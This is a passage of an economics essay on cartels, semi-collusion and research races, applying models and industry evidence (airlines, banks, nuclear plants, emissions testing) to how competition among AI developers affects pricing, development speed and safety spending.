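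More recently, makers of DRAM, the memory chips used in computers, fixed prices despite their expensive factories and constant research. In a civil suit, customers claimed that the companies set up a mailing list to share information because phoning and emailing each other separately was too much trouble.

### How long do cartels last?

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of studies and found that the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. New competitors and disputes over the terms of the agreement broke up more cartels than cheating did.

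*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and a third of those that reached five years also reached ten. The paper's statistical model estimates how each feature of a cartel changes its chance of breaking up in a given year, if it has lasted until then.

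About a third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate a member that sold less than its quota. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from firms that were under theirs. Cartels with compensation rules were less likely to break up. About a fifth of the cartels actually punished a member, and these were more likely to break up.

This doesn't refute the theory that fear of retaliation holds cartels together, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Punishment may also result from a quarrel that was already breaking the cartel up. When one maker of insulated pipes rejected the industry leader's proposed terms, the leader reacted angrily and prices in major markets fell by 20%. That cartel kept meeting, but quarrels may have broken up others.

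Levenstein and Suslow also tested whether impatient firms make poor cartel members, using market interest rates and the finances of the weakest firm in each cartel. Interest rates had little effect, but cartels were more likely to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy. An AI developer running short of cash would be a risky cartel partner for the same reason.

Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels. Only about a sixth broke up before the authorities intervened, so there are few clear cases of collapse from within. Levenstein and Suslow attribute six of these breakups mainly to cheating. Others happened because producers outside the cartel grew too large. In vitamin B6, Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up. AI developers who agreed to keep prices high would face a similar threat from Chinese competitors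 and open-weight models.

### Which cartels do researchers never see?

In 1999 the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble for fixing vitamin prices. To reduce its penalty, it told the European Commission about another of its cartels, in the feed additive methionine. It did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, for which the Commission later fined it.

According to Levenstein and Suslow, the difference was that the methionine cartel no longer had much effect on the price, because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market, so that cartel was worth more to Rhône-Poulenc than the methionine cartel it gave up.

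Samples of convicted cartels therefore miss some of the most profitable ones and many that failed quickly. If the authorities have a 10% chance of catching a cartel in any year, a cartel that breaks up after one year has a 90% chance of escaping, while one that would run for ten years has about a 35% chance. Levenstein and Suslow think this makes the average life of a cartel look longer than it is.

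Firms that collude tacitly are even harder to count, since they may never meet or write anything down. In the 1950s, British customers and officials suspected collusion in ten industries that had registered no agreement. Symeonidis found that the five largest firms in these industries together had 65% of sales on average, compared with 61% in the registered cartels and 52% in competitive industries. Firms in very concentrated industries may not have needed an agreement, or their customers may have mistaken similar prices for collusion.

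The British register has fewer gaps, but it covers firms that could collude openly. They could meet in trade associations and circulate price lists, which made it easier for large groups to coordinate. AI developers can't legally fix prices this way, so the lack of a link between concentration and collusion in Britain is weak evidence about AI. Among the 81 international cartels, which had to operate in secret, the four largest firms controlled 75% of the industry on average.

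### What happens when firms agree only on price?

British cartels fixed minimum prices, discounts and conditions of sale, but Symeonidis found that firms decided their own research spending in all but one or two industries. Some firms shared technical information, worked together on research or had to license their patents to other cartel members, but this rarely came close to an agreement on how much research to do.

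Economists call it semi-collusion when firms collude on one thing and compete on another. This can make the remaining competition fiercer. If an agreement raises the profit on each sale, firms will spend more to win customers in ways the agreement still allows.

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, showed that firms that agree on a price can end up worse off than if they had not. Suppose two AI developers each sell 5 billion units a year, and each can spend an extra $10 billion on research. If only one does so, its model is better and it sells 9 billion units while its rival sells 1 billion. If both do, each still sells 5 billion. The profit per unit, before the cost of the extra research, is $2 if they compete on price and $3 if they agree on one.

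| Profit per unit | Neither spends more | Only one spends more | Both spend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (no price agreement) | $10 billion each | $8 billion for the spender, $2 billion for its rival | $0 each |
| $3 (price agreement) | $15 billion each | $17 billion for the spender, $3 billion for its rival | $5 billion each |

Without a price agreement, the extra research would bring in $8 billion of sales profit and cost $10 billion, so neither developer does it, and each makes $10 billion. With the agreement, the same customers would bring in $12 billion, so each developer gains by doing the research, whatever its rival does. Both do it, and each ends up with $5 billion, half of what it made without the agreement. Customers pay $1 more per unit but get better models.

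Collusion on price doesn't always backfire like this. If collusion raised the profit per unit to $5, both developers would still spend the extra $10 billion, but each would make $15 billion. The race also depends on customers switching to the better model, so if the cartel could fix each developer's market share in advance, the extra research would win no customers. But a developer that expected to have the best model would have little reason to accept a fixed share.

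Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, studied firms that invest separately and then collude on price. They found that, under certain assumptions about which outcomes are reasonable, the price agreement is stable in every remaining outcome. So a price cartel can coexist for a long time with a race in research or capacity.

American data on 461 cartel cases and 1,818 firms identified between 1975 and 2016 fit this picture. Firms that colluded increased their research spending by about 16% and their patent filings by about 28%, relative to a comparison group. They also moved into new technical fields. They may have done the extra research to win more of the customers that price fixing had made profitable, or the cartel may simply have given them more money to spend.

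### Cement, airlines and empty seats

Norwegian cement makers raced to build capacity because their cartel rewarded them for it. They sold through a common sales office, which based each firm's share of the domestic market on its share of total production. They exported the surplus at the world price.

Suppose two firms can make cement for $5 a ton, including the cost of the plant. Norwegian customers buy 100 tons at the cartel price of $10, and exports fetch only $4. If each firm makes 50 tons, it earns $250. But a firm that makes 60 tons gets 60/110 of the domestic market, or about 55 tons, and earns $267 even after losing money on its exports. The other firm has the same incentive. They stop expanding only when each makes 150 tons, sells 50 at home, exports 100 at a loss and earns $150 overall.

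Raising the domestic price increases the waste. At $12 a ton, each firm would make 200 tons, and losses on exports would cancel half of the extra profit from Norwegian customers.

Steen and Sørgard, in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, tested a model of this kind on data from 1927 to 1982. They conclude that the model best explains why capacity and exports grew so fast between 1956 and 1967, towards the end of the cartel. Each firm built excess capacity to get a larger quota at home. The firms merged in 1968, which removed the reason to compete for quotas.

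American airlines had a similar problem, although a regulator set their prices. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between states and kept new airlines off the main routes. An airline couldn't attract passengers by charging less, so it offered more flights, better meals and other comforts. Adding a flight could win passengers from a rival, and they paid well above what it cost to carry them. The rival then added flights too. By the early 1970s planes were flying about half empty, and airlines were spending much of the money from high fares on flying empty seats.

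In 1971 the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which enforced airline fares, let three large airlines agree to cut flights on some of their coast-to-coast routes. The airlines needed this separate agreement because controlled fares alone had not limited capacity. A capacity race can therefore happen without anyone cheating on price.

Norway opened its domestic airline market to all Norwegian carriers in April 1994, but only two competed in it. Salvanes, Steen and Sørgard found in *Deregulating Norwegian Airlines* that the two colluded on fares for business travellers, which led them to compete intensely on capacity. They could also still compete on departure times, and they scheduled their business flights closer together than a single airline did on routes where it had no competitor.

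Some cartels restrict capacity directly. CCLE (2026), a South African research centre summarizing work by Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff, gives the examples of steelmakers that close blast furnaces and airlines that agree not to add seats. Fagart and Boshoff point out that capacity outlasts the decision to build it. A capacity cartel can therefore affect the market long after its members stop colluding. Cuts in capacity are also easier to check than cuts in research, because a closed furnace or a missing flight is hard to fake.

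If AI developers agreed only to stop cutting prices, they would probably speed up research. Each customer would be worth more, a better model would still help them win customers, and they would have more money for training. An agreement only to slow research could lower prices by freeing chips to serve customers.

### Does joint research help firms fix prices?

Rivals who work together on research have a legitimate reason to meet, and some of what they learn about each other may help them collude. American law has encouraged joint research ventures since 1984 by reducing the antitrust risk for firms that register them. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) uses those registrations to test whether the ventures help firms collude in the markets where they sell.

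Duso and colleagues treat a fall in the combined market share of a research venture's members as a sign of collusion. A successful venture should make its members' products cheaper or better, so their combined share should rise. If the members use the venture to restrict output and raise prices, customers will turn to other firms and the members' share will fall. The test also corrects for the possibility that a firm's existing performance affects whether it joins, since firms already losing customers might be keener to do so.

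Duso and colleagues found robust evidence of collusion in large networks of direct competitors, which form when the same firms belong to several ventures. This makes sense if each venture gives its members another chance to talk and another benefit to withdraw from a firm that undercuts the others. AI developers that joined several research projects together would form this kind of network, even if every project was about safety rather than price.

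## How does a race for better models differ from a price war?

A firm that cuts its price earns less on each sale, but it can raise the price again next month. In a race to build a better product, a firm spends money now to finish sooner and loses that money if a rival finishes first. Economists began modelling such races in the late 1970s, mostly with a patent as the prize, because a patent goes to the first inventor and leaves the runner-up with little.

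Suppose two firms want a patent worth $10 billion. Each can work slowly, for $1 billion, or fast, for $3 billion. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a firm that works fast while its rival works slowly wins 80% of the time. If both work slowly, each expects to make $4 billion. A firm that speeds up alone expects $5 billion and leaves its rival expecting $1 billion. The rival therefore speeds up too, and each then expects only $2 billion.

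If each firm had already spent $20 billion on laboratories, all of these figures would be $20 billion lower. As with price collusion, this sunk cost would not change either firm's choice, because it is the same whatever the firm does.

A firm that falls far behind may give up. If working fast would give it only a 5% chance of winning, it would be spending $3 billion for an expected return of $500 million. If it gives up, the leader has no rival to beat and can slow down. But a trailing firm that could overtake the leader with one breakthrough has a reason to keep going. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace both possibilities to 1980s models in which firms watch each other's progress.

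People who fall behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this among volunteers playing a simple race game. In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves forward 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely each round, and unsafe steps raise its own risk of a setback. Whoever is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. Volunteers often chose the unsafe step even when the maximum risk was 90%.

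In that game, the risk falls on the player who takes it. Most economic models of AI races assume instead that one developer's haste could ruin all of them, but they reach different conclusions about whether this shared risk makes developers more careful.

### Cutting safety like a price

The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the best combination of skill and speed wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

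In the model described in *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, how much a team minds losing depends on its enmity. A team gets 1 minus its enmity if another team wins, so with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two such teams, and one is ahead by 0.2 on the same scale as safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3. The leader would then cut its own safety, and both would keep cutting until the rival reached zero. The leader would end up at 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the rival would have less reason to gamble, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.4.

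This works like a price war, except that teams cut safety instead of prices. A team with more skill than its rival can keep some safety, just as a firm with lower costs can keep some profit. But customers gain from a price war, at least for a while, whereas everyone bears the risk of a disaster when teams cut safety.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the leader's average advantage from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The danger is smaller when skill varies more, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins.

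*Racing to the precipice* also finds that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this finding, since teams may compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In the two-team example, a leader that learned it was ahead by 0.9 could keep a safety level of 0.9.

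The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others do next, so no team can slow down in return for a rival doing the same.

### Why race towards a loss?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limit on the resources that firms divide between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

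When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to make it worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win, Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A policy that makes compute expensive for everyone could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

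In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when firms deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first firm gets 90% of its value and the second gets 10%. If it isn't, each firm loses $1 trillion, whichever one deployed it.

Going first therefore beats going second once the system is worth more than $250 billion, because the expected gain from leading, 40% of the system's value, then exceeds the $100 billion cost. The $1 trillion loss doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same in both cases. But the first firm expects to profit from deploying only if the system is worth more than about $1.33 trillion. If the value is between $250 billion and $1.33 trillion, a firm deploys even though it expects to lose money.

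A firm that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

The loss cancels out only because Tan compares going first with going second at a single moment, when one of the two firms is about to deploy and the risk is the same whichever does. If both could wait a year while the system became safer, as AGI does over time in Tan's equations, waiting would reduce the expected loss, and the size of the loss would matter again. So the result applies to firms that have already given up on waiting together, and it doesn't show whether they have to give up.

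### When would two rivals slow down?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed rate that the firms don't control. There is no danger while the best model stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

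Suppose that a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, and that safety improves half as fast as the firms can develop models. If both firms race, their profits grow by 1% a month. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 0.5% a month and there is no danger. For simplicity, assume that the risk of disaster is constant whenever models are ahead of safety.

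| Monthly risk of disaster when models are ahead of safety | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Only racing |
| 0.5% to 1% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1% | Only pacing |

When the risk is below 0.5% a month, racing together adds more to profits than the danger takes away, so either firm would abandon a slower pace even if it knew the other would follow. That threshold is reckless for everyone else, because 0.5% a month is about a 6% chance of disaster every year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their profits, and point out that firms would pace more readily if they counted the harm to society.

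Above 1%, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the leader's model, so slowing down keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up.

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but each would race if it expected the other to. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses 1% of profit growth a month, which outweighs the risk it avoids. The firms can keep pacing if each knows that the other will race as soon as it sees its rival racing, much as fear of a price war can sustain a collusive price.

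In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival also slows down, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost about 1.5% of its value for nothing. Rational firms facing the same costs and danger could respond either way, so knowing a developer's costs may not be enough to predict what it will do.

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If safety improves at 80% of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs fall to 0.2% and 0.4% a month.

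Pacing can also come too late. If models are already far ahead of safety, a pause has to be long, and profits and danger both continue while safety catches up. Once the gap is large enough, the firms prefer to keep racing, even if they would have paced from a safer starting point.

### What if a rival can't see the newest model?

AI developers use models internally before they release them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed lag. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead until its new capabilities become public, and its rival can't erase that lead by responding afterward.

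Pacing cannot last if the risk is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and it can survive any lag if the risk is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 2% a month, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 43 months if the risk is 0.75% a month, but only 7 months if it is 0.55%. If profits, risk and discounting all moved ten times as fast, these limits would fall to about four months and about three weeks, respectively.

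Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If profits also take the form used above and the danger keeps rising, they stop exactly where a monopolist would. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

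Trust also matters in that model. If a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, the firm never stops either. With an intermediate level of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Very fast detection removes this problem.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are before making a single irrevocable choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has sped up or stopped while they can still respond. An inspector who confirmed that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how good its models were, would mostly provide the second kind of information.

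### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster developers go because they are competing. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose one fixed share of their compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

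Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have earned, but the danger falls as safety knowledge builds up. Racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, compared with 69 months under a common rule that sets one research share to maximize their joint profit.

The labs hurry for two reasons. First, a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize. Somebody wins the prize whatever the pace, so there is no reason to count this gain when setting a common rule for all the labs. Second, part of the risk a lab creates by speeding up falls on the other labs, which is called the hazard externality. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the risk it adds.

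Gan measures the combined effect by calculating how much danger a month's delay must remove for a lab to accept it. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, so the lab needs a total reduction of about 8.3 points.

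| Forces at work | Compute spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37 months are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

Whether the contest or the hazard externality matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the total reduction from removing both. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of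 the reduction to the contest.

These results depend on chosen inputs and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan built the model to produce an 18-month race by setting the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose 50%.

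The 69 months are a real result of the model, but they depend on assumptions that favor waiting. Each year of safety research cuts the remaining danger by almost two-thirds, and compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69 the labs would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, without anyone in the model paying for it, which is how a research share of 0.06% can be enough to finish. If the common rule may add at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

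Making research safer helps only partly, because racing labs respond by doing more of it. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

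The race would slow if every lab published all its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would add to a danger that it shared in full. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan warns that in practice releases come late, leave things out, and help foreign rivals.

### Do more labs mean a faster race?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree, but in their model more firms divide a single pool of resources. In Gan's model, each new lab has its own compute, and whether more labs mean more danger depends on where the danger comes from.

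If the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab is responsible for a smaller share of it as the number grows. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, an extra lab doesn't reduce the amount the others are responsible for. It does lower each lab's chance of winning the prize, so each may gain less by hurrying. The table applies Gan's formulas to both cases.

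| Number of labs | Danger a month's delay must remove, fixed industry danger | The same, fixed danger per lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |

In the first case, labs race harder with each added competitor. Two labs would use 11% of their compute for research and take almost 28 months to finish, while four would use 95%, the model's maximum, and finish in under 15. In the second case, each lab races hardest when there are three labs. The overall risk still rises as the number of labs grows to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

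The second case seems closer to AI if the main danger is an accident at one company, since adding a fourth developer doesn't make the other three safer. The first fits better if the danger comes mostly from how advanced the technology is, whoever has it. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, so they leave the question mostly open. They note that their argument for stopping under full visibility extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows the others will see it.

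The models also differ in whether rivals slow down when one company does. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they do if the company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's baseline, rivals barely react to a small slowdown. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, they reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety gain that a common rule would bring.

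### What would fixed costs change?

Neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Gan tests whether high fixed costs make developers race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm that slows down saves nothing. Gan leaves customer revenue and compute costs out of the labs' payoff. Adding these costs and revenues to the models would encourage racing in some ways and restraint in others.

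Costs that a firm can avoid by slowing down favour pacing. The next training run is such a cost, except for the chips already under contract. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5% and 1% a month, suppose that racing costs each firm an extra fifth of its profit for as long as the race lasts. With a discount rate of 2% a month, pacing together then beats racing together at any risk above 0.2% a month. If racing costs a third of profit, pacing together is at least as good even with no danger.

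Unavoidable costs may favour racing. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year before paying $8 billion for compute it can't cancel. A disaster that ended the company would also end the payments, so its owners have only $2 billion a year to lose. If another month of development raises the $10 billion by 2%, the owners gain $200 million a year, or 10% of the $2 billion they keep.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped will also stop once the monthly risk of disaster exceeds the percentage by which another month would raise its profit. This developer would stop at a monthly risk of 2% without the contracts and 10% with them. The effect shrinks if earnings outgrow the payments. It also requires payments that are still due, because a disaster can't cancel a cost the developer has already paid.

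Sunk costs don't cancel out here as they did with price collusion, because a disaster wipes out a developer's debt along with its business. Long compute contracts could therefore make a profit-maximizing developer less cautious.

Tan's model does include a cost of deployment, and the timing of that cost matters. A firm that still has to spend $100 billion waits until the system is worth $250 billion. Once it has spent the money, it gains by going first if the system is worth anything at all. Tan also cites work by Helen Weeds in which two rivals both put off an investment they couldn't recover, because the technology is so uncertain that waiting is worth more than going first.

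Customer revenue could also encourage labs either to slow down or to race in Gan's model. Labs that cut research from 50% to 0.06% of their compute would have about 95% of it left for customers, compared with 45% when racing. If customers were waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's were in 2026, slowing down would bring in extra sales. But a better AI model also wins customers long before the race is over, which would make a lead more valuable.

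Fixed costs may matter most by limiting the number of labs. If entry costs kept out the third lab, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75% to 53%. But investors pay such costs only for a large prize, and a larger prize makes each lab race harder. Raising the prize from half to three-quarters of what the three labs stand to earn would push research to the 95% limit.

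## Does less competition mean more safety spending?

In Gan's model, every lab spends 5% of its compute on safety, however many rivals it has. Real developers choose how much to spend, and people disagree about how competition affects that choice. Some argue that rivalry shrinks the profits that pay for caution and leaves a firm with less to lose from an accident. Others argue that a firm without serious rivals neglects safety because its customers can't leave.

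Both could be right, but about different kinds of accidents. Suppose a monopolist makes $10 billion a year and a firm in a competitive market makes $2 billion. An embarrassing failure costs the monopolist 2% of its profit, or $200 million, because few of its customers can switch to another company. It costs the competitive firm 30%, or $600 million, so that firm has more reason to prevent it. But an accident that closed the company would cost the monopolist's owners $10 billion a year and the competitive firm's owners only $2 billion. Competition would then make firms more careful about small failures and less careful about those that could close them. In both cases, the owners ignore the risk to other people.

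### Do profits pay for care?

Airline safety records go back decades, and crashes are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. She allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the general improvement in safety over time.

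Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That suggests the link probably isn't just due to good managers both making more money and running safer airlines.

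The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 16% to 21% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. But accidents are so rare that Rose couldn't rule out an equal effect for airlines of all sizes. The difference between small and large airlines was clearer in reports of less serious incidents. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents when their margins rose by one percentage point, while large airlines reported more when they were more profitable. However, airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents.

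Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors may watch them more closely. If AI developers behave similarly, a bad year would hardly change the safety work of a developer with a rich parent company, such as Google DeepMind, but it might change the safety work of one that depends on its next funding round.

Her result is about profit, which isn't the same as protection from competition. Airlines gained the freedom to compete on fares in 1978, and the accident data show no increase in risk afterwards. Later research also complicates the idea that richer airlines are safer. According to BYU, an American university, its researcher Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. Perhaps managers close to a profit target cut back a little on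 safety without quite deciding to.

### What do the owners stand to lose?

Banks are a better test of whether future profits make firms careful. For decades, American regulators limited where banks could open branches and how much interest they could pay on deposits. These limits reduced competition and made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, more valuable. A bank that failed lost its charter, but its depositors lost little because the government insured them. The government charged risky banks no more for this insurance than safe ones.

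Suppose a bank has $20 million of its owners' money and a charter worth $100 million in future profits. It can take a gamble that gains $100 million half the time and loses $150 million the other half. If the gamble fails, the owners lose their $20 million and the charter, a total of $120 million, and the insurer pays the remaining $130 million of the bank's loss. The owners refuse the gamble because on average they would lose $10 million. If new competitors cut the value of the charter to $50 million, the owners lose only $70 million when the gamble fails. On average they now gain $15 million, so they take it.

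In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had made American banks riskier in this way. His sample, described in his 1988 working paper, was 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were safer.

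Later studies of charter value and risk have given mixed results. The economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló also objected on theoretical grounds that a bank with few rivals can charge its borrowers higher interest. Those borrowers may take bigger risks to repay it, which would make the bank's loans riskier.

AI developers have no deposit insurance, but limited liability has a similar effect, because shareholders can't lose more than their investment, however much harm the company does. An established developer with secure profits has more to lose than one with thin margins, so it might be more careful. Large future profits encouraged banks to be cautious because a bank kept its charter's value by avoiding risk. But profits that still have to be won encourage haste in Gan's model, where the prize goes to the lab that finishes first.

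### What if an accident stops the plant?

Nuclear reactors have very high fixed costs, and an accident can cut off their revenue. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Regulators still set prices for the utilities that kept their reactors. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

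Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years, to remove national trends. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

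The new owners also ran their reactors more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that output rose by 10 percentage points, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed a substantial increase. More running time could have meant more accidents, but Hausman thinks the same incentive improved both output and safety. A reactor costs little to run once built, so a day offline loses the owner most of a day's revenue.

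Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour and saves only $10 a megawatt-hour by shutting down. Each day offline costs its owner $960,000, before any repairs. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to prevent the shutdown. The loss from a shutdown depends on the gap between price and marginal cost, not on the sunk cost of building the reactor. Industries with high fixed costs often have a wide gap when they are doing well.

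The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method, and found a much weaker effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even Lei and Tsai's figures for these events don't show the decline in safety that critics of the sales had predicted.

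The new owners faced competition but still made large profits, so their record offers little evidence of how owners behave when competition squeezes profits. Hausman warns that the owner of a reactor close to shutting for good might skip repairs, since it would have few future profits to protect. She also stresses that the incentive to run a plant safely depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe one, and that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her data can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

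An AI developer with margins like Anthropic's would also lose a lot by withdrawing a model, and it would still owe most of its compute payments. But it could move customers to an older model or use the chips for research, which a nuclear operator can't do. The developer would lose the revenue only if somebody noticed a fault and stopped the model.

### What if customers want less safety?

Competition can make safety worse when customers benefit from carelessness. Many American drivers have to take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. A driver wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe its exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. A garage can fail a dirty car and still keep the customer if its nearest competitor is 50 miles away, but if there are five others on the same street, the driver can go to a more lenient one.

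Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied this market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Limits on what garages could charge probably made the problem worse, because a garage that can't compete on price has more reason to compete on leniency.

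The link between competition and leniency could in principle reflect differences between neighbourhoods, such as the age of the cars. But losing customers whose cars fail is what one would expect if drivers were shopping for a pass.

| Industry | Who bears most of the harm? | Do buyers reward safety? | Does a failure stop the firm from earning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | They would, but they can rarely compare airlines before a crash | Partly |
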